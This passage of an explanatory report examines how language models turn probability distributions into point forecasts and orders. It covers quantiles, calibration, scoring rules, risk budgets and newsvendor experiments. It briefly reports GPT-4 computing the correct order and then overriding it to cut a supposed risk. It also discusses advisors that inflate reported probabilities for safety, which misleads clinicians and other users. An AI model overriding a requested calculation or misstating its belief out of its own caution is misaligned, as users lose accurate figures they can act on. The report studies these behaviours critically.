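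When outcomes are counted in separate units, such as guests, a score that rewards only exact matches makes the most likely value the best report. For continuous quantities, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no score does this, even if the distribution has a single smooth peak. Their proof uses nearly flat distributions, in which a tiny change can move the peak a long way while barely affecting any expected penalty. In practice, a forecaster asked for the "most likely" duration has to choose a rounding or tolerance, and the answer depends on that choice. For the repair, widening the tolerance from 15 to 30 minutes raises the best answer from 27 to 37 minutes.

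### How a language model arrives at one answer

Language models are first trained to predict text, usually with a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities for the next piece of text match the true ones. This loss rewards getting the whole distribution right, and turning that distribution into one answer is a separate step. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods aim for the most likely string of text, which is the right choice only if an exact match is all that counts. In the paper's example, a model guesses the star rating of a product review and gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The most likely rating is five, the median is three and the mean is 3.2.

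Lukasik and colleagues drew 16 answers at a time from PaLM-2 models of three sizes and reported the mean or the median, depending on how the answers were scored. This reduced the error by about 1 to 5 percent compared with the models' ordinary answers, and the largest model improved least. The tasks used scales that ran only up to 5, so the mean, the median and the most likely value could differ only a little, whereas they can differ much more for repair times.

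A model may not report its most likely value. Suppose it writes numbers one digit at a time, always choosing the most likely next digit, and gives a probability of 0.4 to 98 guests, 0.15 to 102, 0.25 to 115 and 0.2 to 120. The most likely first digit is 1, with a total probability of 0.6, and the most likely second digit is also 1, so the model writes 115. The distribution's most likely value is 98, its median is 102 and its mean is about 107. Many systems instead pick each piece of text at random according to its probability, so the answer is a single draw from the distribution and may change if the user asks again.

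Developers can also train a model on the accuracy of its numerical answers, and the reward determines which number is best. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) considers a reward that falls in proportion to the absolute error, which favors the median, and a bell-shaped reward, which favors values where the probability is most concentrated. Developers can choose a reward more for engineering reasons than for what users need. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) switched from raw absolute error to rewards for answers within a set tolerance, because the durations varied so widely that the raw error made training unstable. For the repair, switching from absolute error to a 15-minute tolerance would move the best answer from 60 minutes to 27.

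Training on single answers can also hide a model's uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) shows that under squared error, any spread in the model's answers around the mean adds to the expected penalty. A model trained perfectly on this objective would answer "99 minutes" every time, and a manager who sampled it 100 times to learn the spread of repair times would find none. The paper's alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect averages pinball loss over all quantile levels. Its expected value is lowest when the model's distribution matches the true one.

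### What forecasters report by default

Commercial models usually go through several kinds of training, so theory alone can't settle which feature a model's answer stands for. No one seems to have published a direct test of which feature language models report by default, and there is no good reason to assume it is the mean.

Researchers' prompts often don't specify which feature of a distribution, such as its mean or median, the model should report. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) asked for a film's total earnings as "a single value" without naming a feature, although a few hits can pull the mean of such earnings far above the median. *OpenEstimate* (2025) used a much more careful prompt, which tells the model to choose a distribution and its parameters and gives separate formulas for the median and mean of a lognormal distribution.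 The prompt also warns against entering 30 as the parameter when the intended median is 30 dollars, since that would imply a median of 10 trillion dollars.

Human forecasters differ in what they report. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asked people what they would be earning in four months. The answers were consistent with people reporting their most likely income, but not their mean or median income. Growth forecasts by Federal Reserve staff were consistent with the mean, but not with the median or the most likely value. Language models learn from text by both kinds of forecaster.

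A similar test on a language model would need skewed quantities, such as repair times. If the model reports medians, about half the outcomes should fall below its answers. If it reports means, its errors should average zero. Both checks assume that the model's beliefs are accurate. If its distribution were too high, a model that reported the median could appear to report the mean. Comparing each answer with the model's own sampled distribution would avoid that problem, provided that training had not made the samples too narrow.

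A forecaster may also lean high or low only in some situations. In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) used past forecasts and outcomes to infer which quantile or similar feature a forecaster was reporting. They found that the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and a European weather center's rainfall forecasts tended to exaggerate when extreme events were expected. Dimitriadis and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the growth forecasts were means, but they tested only central features and did not let the feature change with conditions. If the lean varies, a user can't remove it by subtracting a constant.

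### Getting quantiles out of a language model

An agent that needs the 90 percent quantile can ask a model for it, which seems practical for a single quantity but harder for a long series. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of simulated data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It used nine quantiles for each future step from specialized forecasting models, but only medians from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because requests for many quantiles exceeded the output length and caused formatting failures. Some tasks covered up to 864 steps, so nine quantiles for each would have meant almost 7,800 numbers. The two language models still had the best scores in the benchmark, but a median alone doesn't show how large a margin the agent should add.

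Models' reported quantiles also tend to be too close to the center. Qin and Andriushchenko (*QuantSightBench*, 2026) asked 11 models for intervals that should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, and the best model's intervals contained it 79.1 percent of the time. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), models' 99 percent confidence intervals contained the right answer only about 65 percent of the time.

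Sampling a model's answer many times can give very different results from asking it once for a probability distribution. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one travel destination produced only two places, while a single request for a probability distribution produced about 35. Choosing a destination differs from forecasting a quantity, but the result suggests that repeated answers can vary little even when the model gives weight to more than one possibility.

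A developer with access to the model's internal activations can also use them to estimate its mean or median. In the study of small predictors, or probes, mentioned earlier, Piskorz and colleagues took the activations of Llama-2-7B after it had read a series of numbers but before it wrote the next one. One part of the probe predicted the number's order of magnitude, and another predicted its value on that scale. Separate probes recovered the model's mean, its median and the answer it would give by choosing the likeliest piece at each step. That last answer was the hardest to recover, which the researchers suggest is because it is a by-product of writing the number piece by piece. It was also a less accurate forecast of the true next value, with a squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.055 for either the mean or the median of the model's samples.

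They then trained probes with pinball loss to predict seven quantiles, from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. On synthetic data, the probes' 90 percent intervals contained about 91 percent of the model's own sampled answers. On real series, the share was 88.5 percent when the probes had trained on other series from the same collections, 82.1 percent on collections they had not seen, and 67.7 percent when they had trained only on synthetic data. These percentages measure agreement with the model's own answers, not with real outcomes. A developer would have to train new probes for each model.

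Developers can also bypass the model's written answers. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the part of the model that produces text with one that outputs several quantiles, and trains it with pinball loss on actual prices. This makes the meaning of each number explicit but requires past outcomes to train on.

### What an advisor should report

An advisor can give a central estimate, a full distribution, or a recommended action with the costs it assumes. As the repair example showed, a central estimate is rarely enough. A full distribution works for users whatever their error costs, though a few quantiles may be enough in practice. A recommended action is the easiest to follow, but it suits only users whose costs are close to the assumed ones.

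It can be reasonable to build the costs into the forecast itself, because many users will act on whatever number they see and few will calculate a quantile. An organizer who orders exactly the number given does far better with "138" than with "100". If every user has the same costs, or if the forecast goes straight to an ordering system, a single number with the margin included is simple and correct.

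A forecast with a hidden margin causes trouble when somebody else needs to use it. Suppose a seller of souvenir shirts expects every guest to want one, and loses 9 on each unsold shirt but only 1 on each missed sale. The seller should stock the 10 percent quantile, which is 62 shirts, but can't work that out from an unexplained "138 guests". The margin also looks like a mistake to anyone who checks the forecasts, because turnout will be below them about 90 percent of the time. A developer who "corrects" this bias will remove the margin that users were relying on.

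A user may also add a second margin without realizing that the number already includes one. If the advisor gives 138 and the organizer treats it as the expected turnout, the organizer will add another 38 and order about 177 meals. The expected cost is then about 77, almost all of it from wasted food, while the best order has an expected cost of 53. Ordering 177 would make sense only if a missing meal were about 190 times as bad as a surplus one. If a cautious caterer adds a third margin, the order reaches 215 and the expected cost about 115.

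In this example, padding twice still has a much lower expected cost than not padding at all, which has an expected cost of about 120. An advisor causes a bigger loss by reporting 100 to an organizer who assumes the margin is included than by reporting 138 to one who adds a second margin. This is a reason to make sure somebody adds the margin, but it doesn't justify hiding the margin.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose an advisor believes that a patient has a 20 percent chance of needing emergency care but reports 40 percent to be on the safe side. The clinician at the remote clinic uses a threshold of 33 percent, which already allows for the greater harm of a missed emergency. The clinician will therefore send the only ambulance for a patient who, based on the advisor's real belief, should stay at home.

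The advisor should report its belief and the error costs separately. It could say, "I expect about 100 guests, with a 10 percent chance of more than 138. If a missing meal is nine times as bad as a surplus one, I recommend ordering 138." A user in a hurry can follow the recommendation and see that it already includes a margin, while a user with different costs can see which assumption to change.

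The assumed costs needn't be exact, but larger errors matter more. If a missing meal really costs 5 instead of 9, the best order is 129, with an expected cost of 45, and the recommended order of 138 has an expected cost of only 47. If a missing meal costs no more than a surplus one, ordering 138 has an expected cost of 41, compared with 24 for ordering 100.

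## What happens when the system's probabilities are wrong?

When error costs are lopsided, an agent's decision depends on the tail of its distribution, which is usually the part it has the least evidence about. If a missing meal and a surplus meal cost the same, the agent should order enough for the median turnout, and misjudging how much turnout varies does no harm as long as the median is right. But if a missing meal costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the right order depends on how far above 100 turnout might go.

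Suppose turnout still has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, but the agent believes the standard deviation is 15. It orders 100 + 1.28 × 15, or about 119 meals. It expects to have enough food at 90 percent of events but has enough at only about 74 percent. The average cost is about 67, compared with 53 for the best order. The agent can't detect the problem from its own forecast, which implies a cost of only about 26.

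The same mistake does more damage as the cost ratio rises:

| Cost of a missing meal (surplus = 1) | Order | Best order | Events with enough food (intended) | Expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% (50%) | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 110 | 120 | 63% (75%) | 40 | 38 |
| 9 | 119 | 138 | 74% (90%) | 67 | 53 |
| 99 | 135 | 170 | 88% (99%) | 216 | 80 |

The tail also has the least evidence. Out of 100 past events, only about ten will have had a turnout above the 90 percent quantile, and about one above the 99 percent quantile. An agent that estimated quantiles directly from those 100 turnouts would typically be off by about 4 meals for the median, 5 for the 90 percent quantile and 11 for the 99 percent quantile. Assuming a bell curve reduces these errors by using all the data, but the agent's order then depends on the curve having the right shape in the tail,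 which the agent can barely check with a handful of extreme events.

The overconfidence that researchers have measured in language models could raise the expected cost a little or a lot. On a bell curve, the intervals from the best model in Qin and Andriushchenko's tests correspond to a standard deviation about a quarter too small. An agent with that fault would order 129 meals at an expected cost of 55, barely above the minimum. The much narrower intervals that Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 instead of 30. An agent with that fault would order 114 meals at an expected cost of about 77. Exaggerating the uncertainty can raise the expected cost just as much. An agent that believed the standard deviation was 60 would also face an expected cost of about 77, because it would order the same 177 meals as the organizer who added the margin twice.

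### Errors that cross the threshold

In a yes-or-no decision, a wrong probability does harm only if it puts the system on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The clinician who regards a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral has a threshold of about 9 percent for referring a patient. If a system reports 60 percent for a patient whose real chance of an emergency is 90 percent, the clinician still correctly refers the patient. If it reports 8 percent for a patient whose real chance is 12 percent, the clinician keeps the patient at home. If an unnecessary referral counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is then 1.2 instead of 0.88, so this 4-point error adds 0.32 to the expected loss, while the 30-point error adds nothing.

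In general, a decision on the wrong side of the threshold p* loses

(c_FP + c_FN) × |p − p*|,

where p is the true probability. An average calibration error therefore can't tell a user how much a system's mistakes will cost, because it counts errors that change no decision. Which errors matter also depends on the user. The clinician at the remote clinic, whose threshold is 33 percent, would lose nothing from either of these errors.

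Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied fast models that return a score for a yes-or-no decision instead of text. They show that, among cases that score below a threshold, the share in which the event happens equals the group's average score plus its average calibration error. Calibration errors above the threshold don't affect this share.

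One task was to discard irrelevant documents from a search. Fine-tuning a small model called Kev worsened its average calibration error from 5 to 16 points, but the chance that it scored a relevant document above an irrelevant one rose from 60 to 81 percent. Only the fine-tuned version could discard a useful share of the irrelevant documents, about half, while keeping relevant ones below 15 percent of all the documents it discarded.

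### Scoring probabilities by the decisions they lead to

An evaluator can avoid this problem by making a decision from the system's distribution and measuring the result. Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-SAA* for ordering stock, setting prices and choosing which products to offer. They had a language model produce a distribution and calculated the best action as if that distribution were true. The score is the ratio between that action's actual expected result and the best achievable one, with a maximum of 1. The agent that misjudged the spread of turnout would score 53/67, or 0.79, at a cost ratio of nine, and 0.37 at a cost ratio of 99. A bad distribution can lead to a good decision by luck, so the researchers varied the costs and reported both the average and the worst score.

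The test of the stock decision used 30 weeks of H&M sales data for 300 trouser products. Each model took a product's description, along with the descriptions and past sales of 100 other products, and predicted the mean and standard deviation of weekly demand. A crude baseline used the pooled sales of all 300 products as the forecast for each one. Averaged over critical fractiles from 1 to 99 percent, the four models did about as well as the baseline, but their worst scores were substantially better. The models' advantage seems to be that they avoid very poor orders when the cost ratio is unfavorable.

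The pricing task used data on what people in the Philippines would pay for six cocoa products. When the seller's unit cost was between 0 and 32 pesos, prices based on GPT-4o's samples earned 92 percent of the highest possible profit on average. Prices based on a uniform distribution earned 72 percent, even though the uniform distribution was closer to the real distribution on one standard measure, the largest gap between cumulative probabilities. GPT-4o's answers clustered on round numbers, as people's do, and the best price is often at one of those clusters.

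When unit costs ranged up to 100 pesos, the order reversed, with 61 percent for GPT-4o's samples and 67 percent for the uniform distribution. At a high unit cost, the seller can profit only from the buyers willing to pay the most, so profit depends on the upper tail. A decision-based score is therefore informative only if the evaluator tests costs like those the user will face.

The product-choice task, which used rankings of ten kinds of sushi, also shows that a general measure of distance can be a poor guide to the quality of decisions. GPT-4o's sampled rankings and random rankings were equally far from the real ones, at 0.23 on a common measure. But when the menu had room for two kinds, choices based on GPT-4o's rankings achieved 96 percent of the best possible customer satisfaction, compared with 71 percent for choices based on the random rankings.

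### How training can distort or improve probabilities

Further training can make accurate probabilities inaccurate. Developers often train models on comparisons, because it is easier for a judge to pick the better of two answers than to supply the right one. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons in which the judge picks which of two possible outcomes is closer to what happened. Bradley-Terry training then raises the chosen outcome's probability relative to the other's.

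An impossible outcome can be judged closer to the truth than a possible one. At the event with 80 certain guests and a possible coach party of 200, turnout is either 80 or 280. A judge asked whether 100 or 280 was closer to the real turnout would choose 100 whenever turnout was 80, which is nine times out of ten. A model trained on enough comparisons like this will give some probability to the impossible turnout of 100.

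Shi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. They calculated the true probabilities by running each push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction. The hazard probabilities from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were initially off by only 2.4 points on average. After training on 64 comparisons per situation, the model gave about 40 percent of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in that situation.

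The robot went ahead if the model estimated the chance of a hazard at 23 percent or less, a threshold the researchers had chosen for the original model. With a successful push scored as 100 and a hazard as -300, the retrained model averaged 10.3 points per decision. A control model trained on the same comparisons, but with a formula that accounts for how the judge decides, averaged 13.4. The retrained model overestimated the chance of a hazard, so the robot wrongly held back in about 13 percent of situations, up from 1.7 percent. Raising the threshold to between 42 and 46 percent removed the loss, because the model still ranked the situations by danger fairly well. But to find the new threshold, the researchers needed the true probabilities, which the comparisons were meant to replace.

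The effect of the distortion depended heavily on the decision. When a hazard was nine times as bad as a success was good, the distorted model beat the control by 5 to 6 points, because its exaggeration acted as an accidental safety margin. When the researchers removed four physically impossible outcomes from the model's options, it still misplaced nearly 30 percent of its probability, but the average loss fell below 1 point. When the robot had to pick the best of several pushes, there was no threshold to adjust, and in the original set-up the distorted model lost about 5 to 6 points more than the control. These results come from one small model on one task, so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

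Developers can instead reward a model for accurate probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives the model its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate. The score is in effect a weighted average of decision penalties over many thresholds. At a threshold of q, the penalty is 1 − q for a miss and q for a false alarm, and scoring rules differ in how they weight the thresholds. The Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, weights them all equally. The Beta(2,8) rule gives the most weight to thresholds near 12 percent, where a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm. In theory, a developer can therefore choose a reward that reflects how bad each kind of error is for its users.

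Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, once with each of five proper scoring rules as the reward, and tested it on another 965. Four of the rules, including Beta(2,8), reduced the average calibration error from 11 points to between 4 and 6. The fifth, which concentrates on thresholds near 50 percent, reduced it only to 9.5. The model trained on the logarithmic score gave the steadiest forecasts, which is useful to an agent that acts on a single answer.

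The Brier scores of the four better versions ranged from 0.165 to 0.168, compared with 0.186 before training. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so the order of these four may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues scored forecasts, not the consequences of decisions, so it is unclear whether training on Beta(2,8) leads to better decisions when misses are the worse error.

### Recalibration and fitted thresholds

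A developer who has records of past forecasts and outcomes can correct a model's probabilities without retraining the model. To recalibrate yes-or-no forecasts, the developer groups past cases by stated probability and checks how often the event happened in each group. If it happened in 20 percent of the cases with a stated probability of 40 percent, the developer changes future forecasts of 40 percent to 20 percent.

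The same method works for quantiles. The agent that underestimated the spread would find that turnout stayed below its 90 percent quantile at only 74 percent of events, and below its 99.5 percent quantile at 90 percent. It should therefore order 138 meals, its 99.5 percent quantile.

Recalibration corrects only the average error at each level of stated probability. If the agent underestimates the spread at weddings and overestimates it at board meetings, the errors may cancel in the records, and the correction will leave both kinds of order wrong. Recalibration also doesn't help a model tell dangerous cases from safe ones. And it assumes that events forecast at 40 percent will keep happening as often as they did in the records. An increase in the number of 40 percent forecasts does no harm, but an epidemic that makes emergencies more common among patients with the same symptoms would make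 the correction wrong, and so could a new version of the model.

A simpler remedy is to try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, much as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues fitted thresholds on reviewed cases in their triage study. The developer then estimates only one number, and only scores near that threshold have to keep the same meaning. But the fitted threshold suits only one cost ratio, and it can go out of date when the model changes. The robot's 23 percent threshold, for example, worked well until the extra training.

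### Risk budgets

A threshold may work well on past cases partly by luck. Messoudi and Mansar measured how much this matters when a system has a risk budget, which limits the share of bad cases among those it lets through. For example, a filter might have to ensure that no more than 15 percent of the prompts it allows are harmful. They compared three ways of choosing a threshold on 47 combinations of model and dataset, with budgets from 5 to 50 percent.

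Setting the threshold equal to the budget would be safe if the scores were calibrated. But the error rate on new cases exceeded the budget in 42 percent of the settings where it could be measured, by as much as 73 percentage points. With a threshold that only just met the budget on labelled cases, the error rate on new cases exceeded the budget in 52 percent of settings, but the average excess was only about 1 percentage point. Exceeding the budget about half the time is unsurprising, because this method leaves no margin for chance differences between the labelled cases and new ones.

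The third method, Learn Then Test, adds that margin. It checks candidate thresholds in an order fixed in advance and accepts one only if the observed number of errors would be improbably low for a system that exceeded the budget. It stops at the first failure. As the researchers configured it, the method has at most a 10 percent chance of selecting a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the budget. In the tests, the measured error rate exceeded the budget in 8 percent of settings, and the average excess was 0.1 points.

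The guarantee requires a lot of labelled data. Even if the system makes no errors, it must let through 45 labelled cases to certify a 5 percent budget and 230 to certify a 1 percent budget. At 5 percent, Learn Then Test found an acceptable threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations. For the others, the system would have to block everything or keep every document.

A risk budget also differs from a cost ratio. The clinician with a 9 percent threshold should refer every patient whose risk is above 9 percent. A 9 percent budget for patients kept at home would be laxer, because the clinician could keep a patient at home despite a 20 percent chance of an emergency if enough patients with a 1 percent chance brought the average down.

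The guarantee also requires a stronger assumption than recalibration does, because future cases must come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, including the same mix of easy and borderline cases. If more borderline patients arrive, the average risk among those kept at home can rise even though each score still corresponds to the same risk as before.

### Deciding without a trusted forecast

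Sometimes a decision-maker has the results of one trial and no probabilities worth trusting. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, considers a planner choosing between a treatment with known results and a new one tested on a limited sample. The planner calculates each decision rule's regret, which is the expected loss from ending up with the inferior treatment, for every possible true effect of the new treatment. The planner then chooses the rule whose highest regret is lowest. If wrongly adopting the new treatment is worse than wrongly rejecting it, the planner first multiplies the regret from wrong adoption by a weight K.

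When the estimated improvement has a normally distributed error, the best rule is to adopt the new treatment if the estimate exceeds a certain number of standard errors. With K = 1 that number is zero, so the planner adopts whichever treatment looks better. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) gives equations for this case, and solving them for K = 9 gives about 0.8 standard errors. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error, and so halves the estimated improvement the planner needs to see.

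A conventional one-sided test at the 5 percent level is much stricter, requiring an estimated benefit of at least 1.64 standard errors. Its highest regret is about 0.84 standard errors from wrongly rejecting a treatment and about 0.008 from wrongly adopting one, so it is right for a planner with a K of about 102. For a test at the 1 percent level, Opocher gives a K of about 970.

Tetenov (2017) points out in his class slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, that the 5 percent test would imply a weight of only 19 on wrong adoption if the size of an error didn't matter. The weight rises to 102 under minimax regret because very harmful treatments almost never pass the test, while quite beneficial ones often fail it. Few planners who use the 5 percent level would probably say that wrong adoption is 102 times as bad as wrong rejection.

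Minimax regret protects a planner against bad probabilities by not using any, but it also ignores good ones. The planner's choice may therefore depend on a worst case that everybody considers implausible. An agent with even a roughly reliable forecast will usually do better by minimizing expected cost.

The standard version of the method also assumes that the people in the trial resemble those who will receive the treatment. Opocher describes an extension by Jörg Stoye that allows for a difference between the two groups while weighting both errors equally. If the possible difference is small compared with the sampling error, the planner should still adopt whichever treatment looks better. If it is larger, the best rule is to choose partly at random, with a treatment more likely to be chosen the better it did in the trial. If it is so large that the trial can't show which treatment is better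 for the new group, the planner should toss a coin, and a bigger trial on the original group would not help.

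## Do language models order the right quantity when shortage and surplus cost different amounts?

Language models that set orders themselves usually respond too weakly to the costs of shortage and surplus. When shortages become much more expensive, the models increase their orders only a little, by far less than the quantile rule requires. Some also hold too much stock when shortage and surplus cost the same. People also respond too weakly to these costs, so experiments on people are the natural benchmark.

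### How people order

In 2000, Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon asked people how many units to order of a product that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Unsold units were worthless. The high-margin version cost 3 francs a unit, so each missed sale lost 9 francs of profit and each unsold unit lost 3, which made 225 the best order. The low-margin version cost 9 francs a unit, which reversed the losses and made 75 the best order. On average, people ordered 177 units of the high-margin version and 134 of the low-margin one.

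Researchers call this tendency to order too close to average demand the pull-to-center effect. It reduced profits more when the margin was low. Ordering 177 high-margin units every round earns about 970 francs a round, compared with 1,017 for the best order. Ordering 134 low-margin units earns about 46 francs a round, compared with 114 for the best order.

Risk aversion can't explain both errors, because a seller who feared losses would order too little of both products. Many researchers favor anchoring, in which people start from the average demand of 150 and adjust too little. People may also overestimate how predictable demand is, the mistake that led the agent in the previous section to order too few meals. Or they may chase demand, moving each order toward the last round's sales, which pulls orders toward 150 because that is the average demand. All three explanations predict average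 orders between 150 and the best order, so we can't tell them apart from the averages alone.

The effect seems to weaken with enough practice. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes an experiment in which people saw the results of their chosen stock level every few seconds. After seeing hundreds of outcomes, instead of the usual few dozen, they ordered closer to the best quantity.

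### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the same task to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. Each model played 15 rounds in each condition and learned its profit and the actual demand after every round. The researchers repeated each condition ten times with different demand sequences, and added two other demand distributions. These models are now old, but the experiment remains one of the clearest tests of whether orders follow costs. The table gives the average orders when the prompt did not include the formula for the best order, with the high-margin order first in each cell:

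| Demand | Best orders | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 225, 75 | 182, 175 | 176, 169 | 148, 158 | 177, 134 |
| Bell curve | 184, 117 | 181, 176 | 170, 158 | 154, 154 | not tested |
| Lognormal | 165, 135 | 168, 164 | 166, 139 | 145, 147 | not tested |

Under uniform demand, the best order falls by 150 units when the margin drops. People cut their orders by 43 units, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by 7, and LLaMA-8B ordered 11 more. A seller who ordered 175 units every round at the low margin, as GPT-4 did on average, would lose about 84 francs a round.

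Testing a model at a single cost setting can make it look more skilled than it is. When demand followed a bell curve, GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount whether the margin was high or low. Its order was only 3 units from the best one at the high margin, but 59 units too high at the low margin.

In Liu and colleagues' table, GPT-4o and GPT-4 were equally far from the best order under uniform demand when they ordered without the formula, by 71 units on average across the two margins. For orders placed without the formula, the table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that GPT-4o was near-optimal and that the more sophisticated GPT-4 was the least rational.

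GPT-4o ordered almost perfectly when the prompt included the formula. In a version with demand between 901 and 1,200, its average orders were within about 1 unit of the best quantity. GPT-4's were off by 5 to 14 units, sometimes because it calculated the right answer and then adjusted it to reduce a supposed risk. LLaMA-8B's were off by as much as 123 units. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' architecture rather than a lack of knowledge, because errors persisted even with the formula. But the formula removed nearly all of GPT-4o's error and most of GPT-4's, so the main problem for these two models seems to have been that they didn't apply the rule unless someone supplied it.

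GPT-4o also came close to the best orders without the formula under lognormal demand, but this is weaker evidence of skill. The best orders are only 15 units either side of 150, so any order near 150 would be close. The prompt also gave only an approximate mean and a range, and described the demand as skewed to the right. GPT-4o could not have calculated the best orders exactly from this, so its accuracy may be partly luck.

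The comparison with people may overstate how much worse the models did. Liu and colleagues stress that GPT-4 ordered 100 too many units of the low-margin product, 70 percent more than the human excess of 59. But another table in their paper scores how far people moved from the mean toward the best order, split by which product they saw first. Those scores imply that people ordered about 135 low-margin units if they saw the high-margin product first, and about 171 if they saw the low-margin one first. The human average of 134 matches only the first group. If the scores are right, the second group ordered nearly as much as the models did.

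Anchoring on the mean doesn't fully explain the models' orders either. A seller who starts at the mean of 150 and adjusts too little toward 75 should order an amount between the two, but GPT-4 ordered 175 and GPT-4o ordered 169. Their written explanations focused on avoiding whichever error cost less, leftovers or missed sales.

It is unclear whether models chase demand more than people do. In Liu and colleagues' tests under uniform demand, GPT-4o moved its order toward the last round's demand in 83 to 100 percent of cases after its largest misses, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. But Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* that, in a newsvendor task and an auction, models' choices varied less from round to round than people's did.

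Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, also found less demand chasing than in people. They measured anchoring with a factor α, defined by

order = mean + (1 − α) × (best order − mean).

A model with an α of 0 places the best order, and one with an α of 1 orders the mean. On a high-margin product, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.4, and GPT-4o had one between 0.9 and 1. DeepSeek-V3 had an α of 1.375, so it ordered less than the mean when it should have ordered more. For the original meal order, these α values would give 138, 123, about 100 and 86 meals, respectively.

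Prompting Qwen-2.5 to reflect more carefully reduced its anchoring factor from 0.70 to about 0.26. However, the reported factors come only from the high-margin product. A model biased against leftover stock would also order too little of that product and would get the same factor as one that anchors on the mean.

### The quantiles that newer models' orders imply

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 stock problems, 720 with artificial demand and 600 with H&M sales data. Unsold stock carried over to the next period. A missed sale cost 1, 4 or 19 times as much as holding a unit for one period, which corresponds to a target quantile of 50, 80 or 95 percent.

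The researchers calculated the share of periods in which each method had stock left over. If every order arrived immediately, a well-calibrated seller's share should match the target quantile. For comparison, they ran a standard optimization rule that estimates demand from past sales and orders up to a level set by the costs:

| Who set the order | Target 50% | Target 80% | Target 95% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
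| GPT-5 Mini | 54.4% | 54.6% | 58.1% | 3.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 2.8 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.7% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 7.8 points |
| Optimization rule | 47.0% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 12.7 points |

The gap between a model's share and the target isn't a fair measure of the model's error, because the optimization rule also misses the higher targets badly. In two thirds of the problems, deliveries took several periods or were unpredictable, and some orders never arrived. The rule ordered too little because it assumed that lost orders were still on their way. The rule's share of 59.7 percent would imply a cost ratio of about 1.5, but the rule was using 19.

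The change in orders between cost settings is more informative, because every method had the same delivery problems. All three models changed their orders less than the rule did, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini hardly changed theirs at all.

Gemini's results with steady demand and immediate delivery support the same conclusion. When shortages and surpluses cost the same, Gemini earned 62 percent of the profit available to a seller who knew demand in advance, while the rule earned 78 percent. When shortages cost 19 times as much as surpluses, both earned about 97 percent. A seller who kept plenty of stock whatever the costs would also do well when shortages are expensive and badly when they aren't.

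The models had advantages over the optimization rule when demand shifted or deliveries failed. In one problem, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. Gemini identified several shipments as lost, estimated that only 390 units were on their way, and ordered 210 more. But it also mistook random variation for lasting change. When demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25, it treated a single period with demand of 145 as a permanent increase.

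Combining Gemini with the rule worked better than using either alone. Averaged over all the problems, Gemini scored 0.494 and the rule 0.445, where 1 is the profit with perfect foresight. The score was 0.501 when Gemini supplied the forecasts and the rule set the order, and 0.538 when Gemini saw the rule's recommendation but made the final decision.

Giving Gemini the final say did better mainly because Gemini could work around lost orders. When delivery times were fixed, letting the rule set the order was better. It also made the stock level respond more to costs: the level changed by 10.5 points between the lowest and highest targets, compared with 6.9 when Gemini had the final say. So the better arrangement depends on whether a faulty assumption about deliveries or a weak response to costs is the bigger danger.

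In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, Baek, Fu and colleagues let people make the final decision on three of the problems. People who saw recommendations from both the rule and the model scored 0.534, compared with 0.466 for people who saw only the rule's recommendations and 0.482 for the automated combination. People who could only give the model occasional guidance scored 0.464.

### Recognizing a problem and still ordering badly

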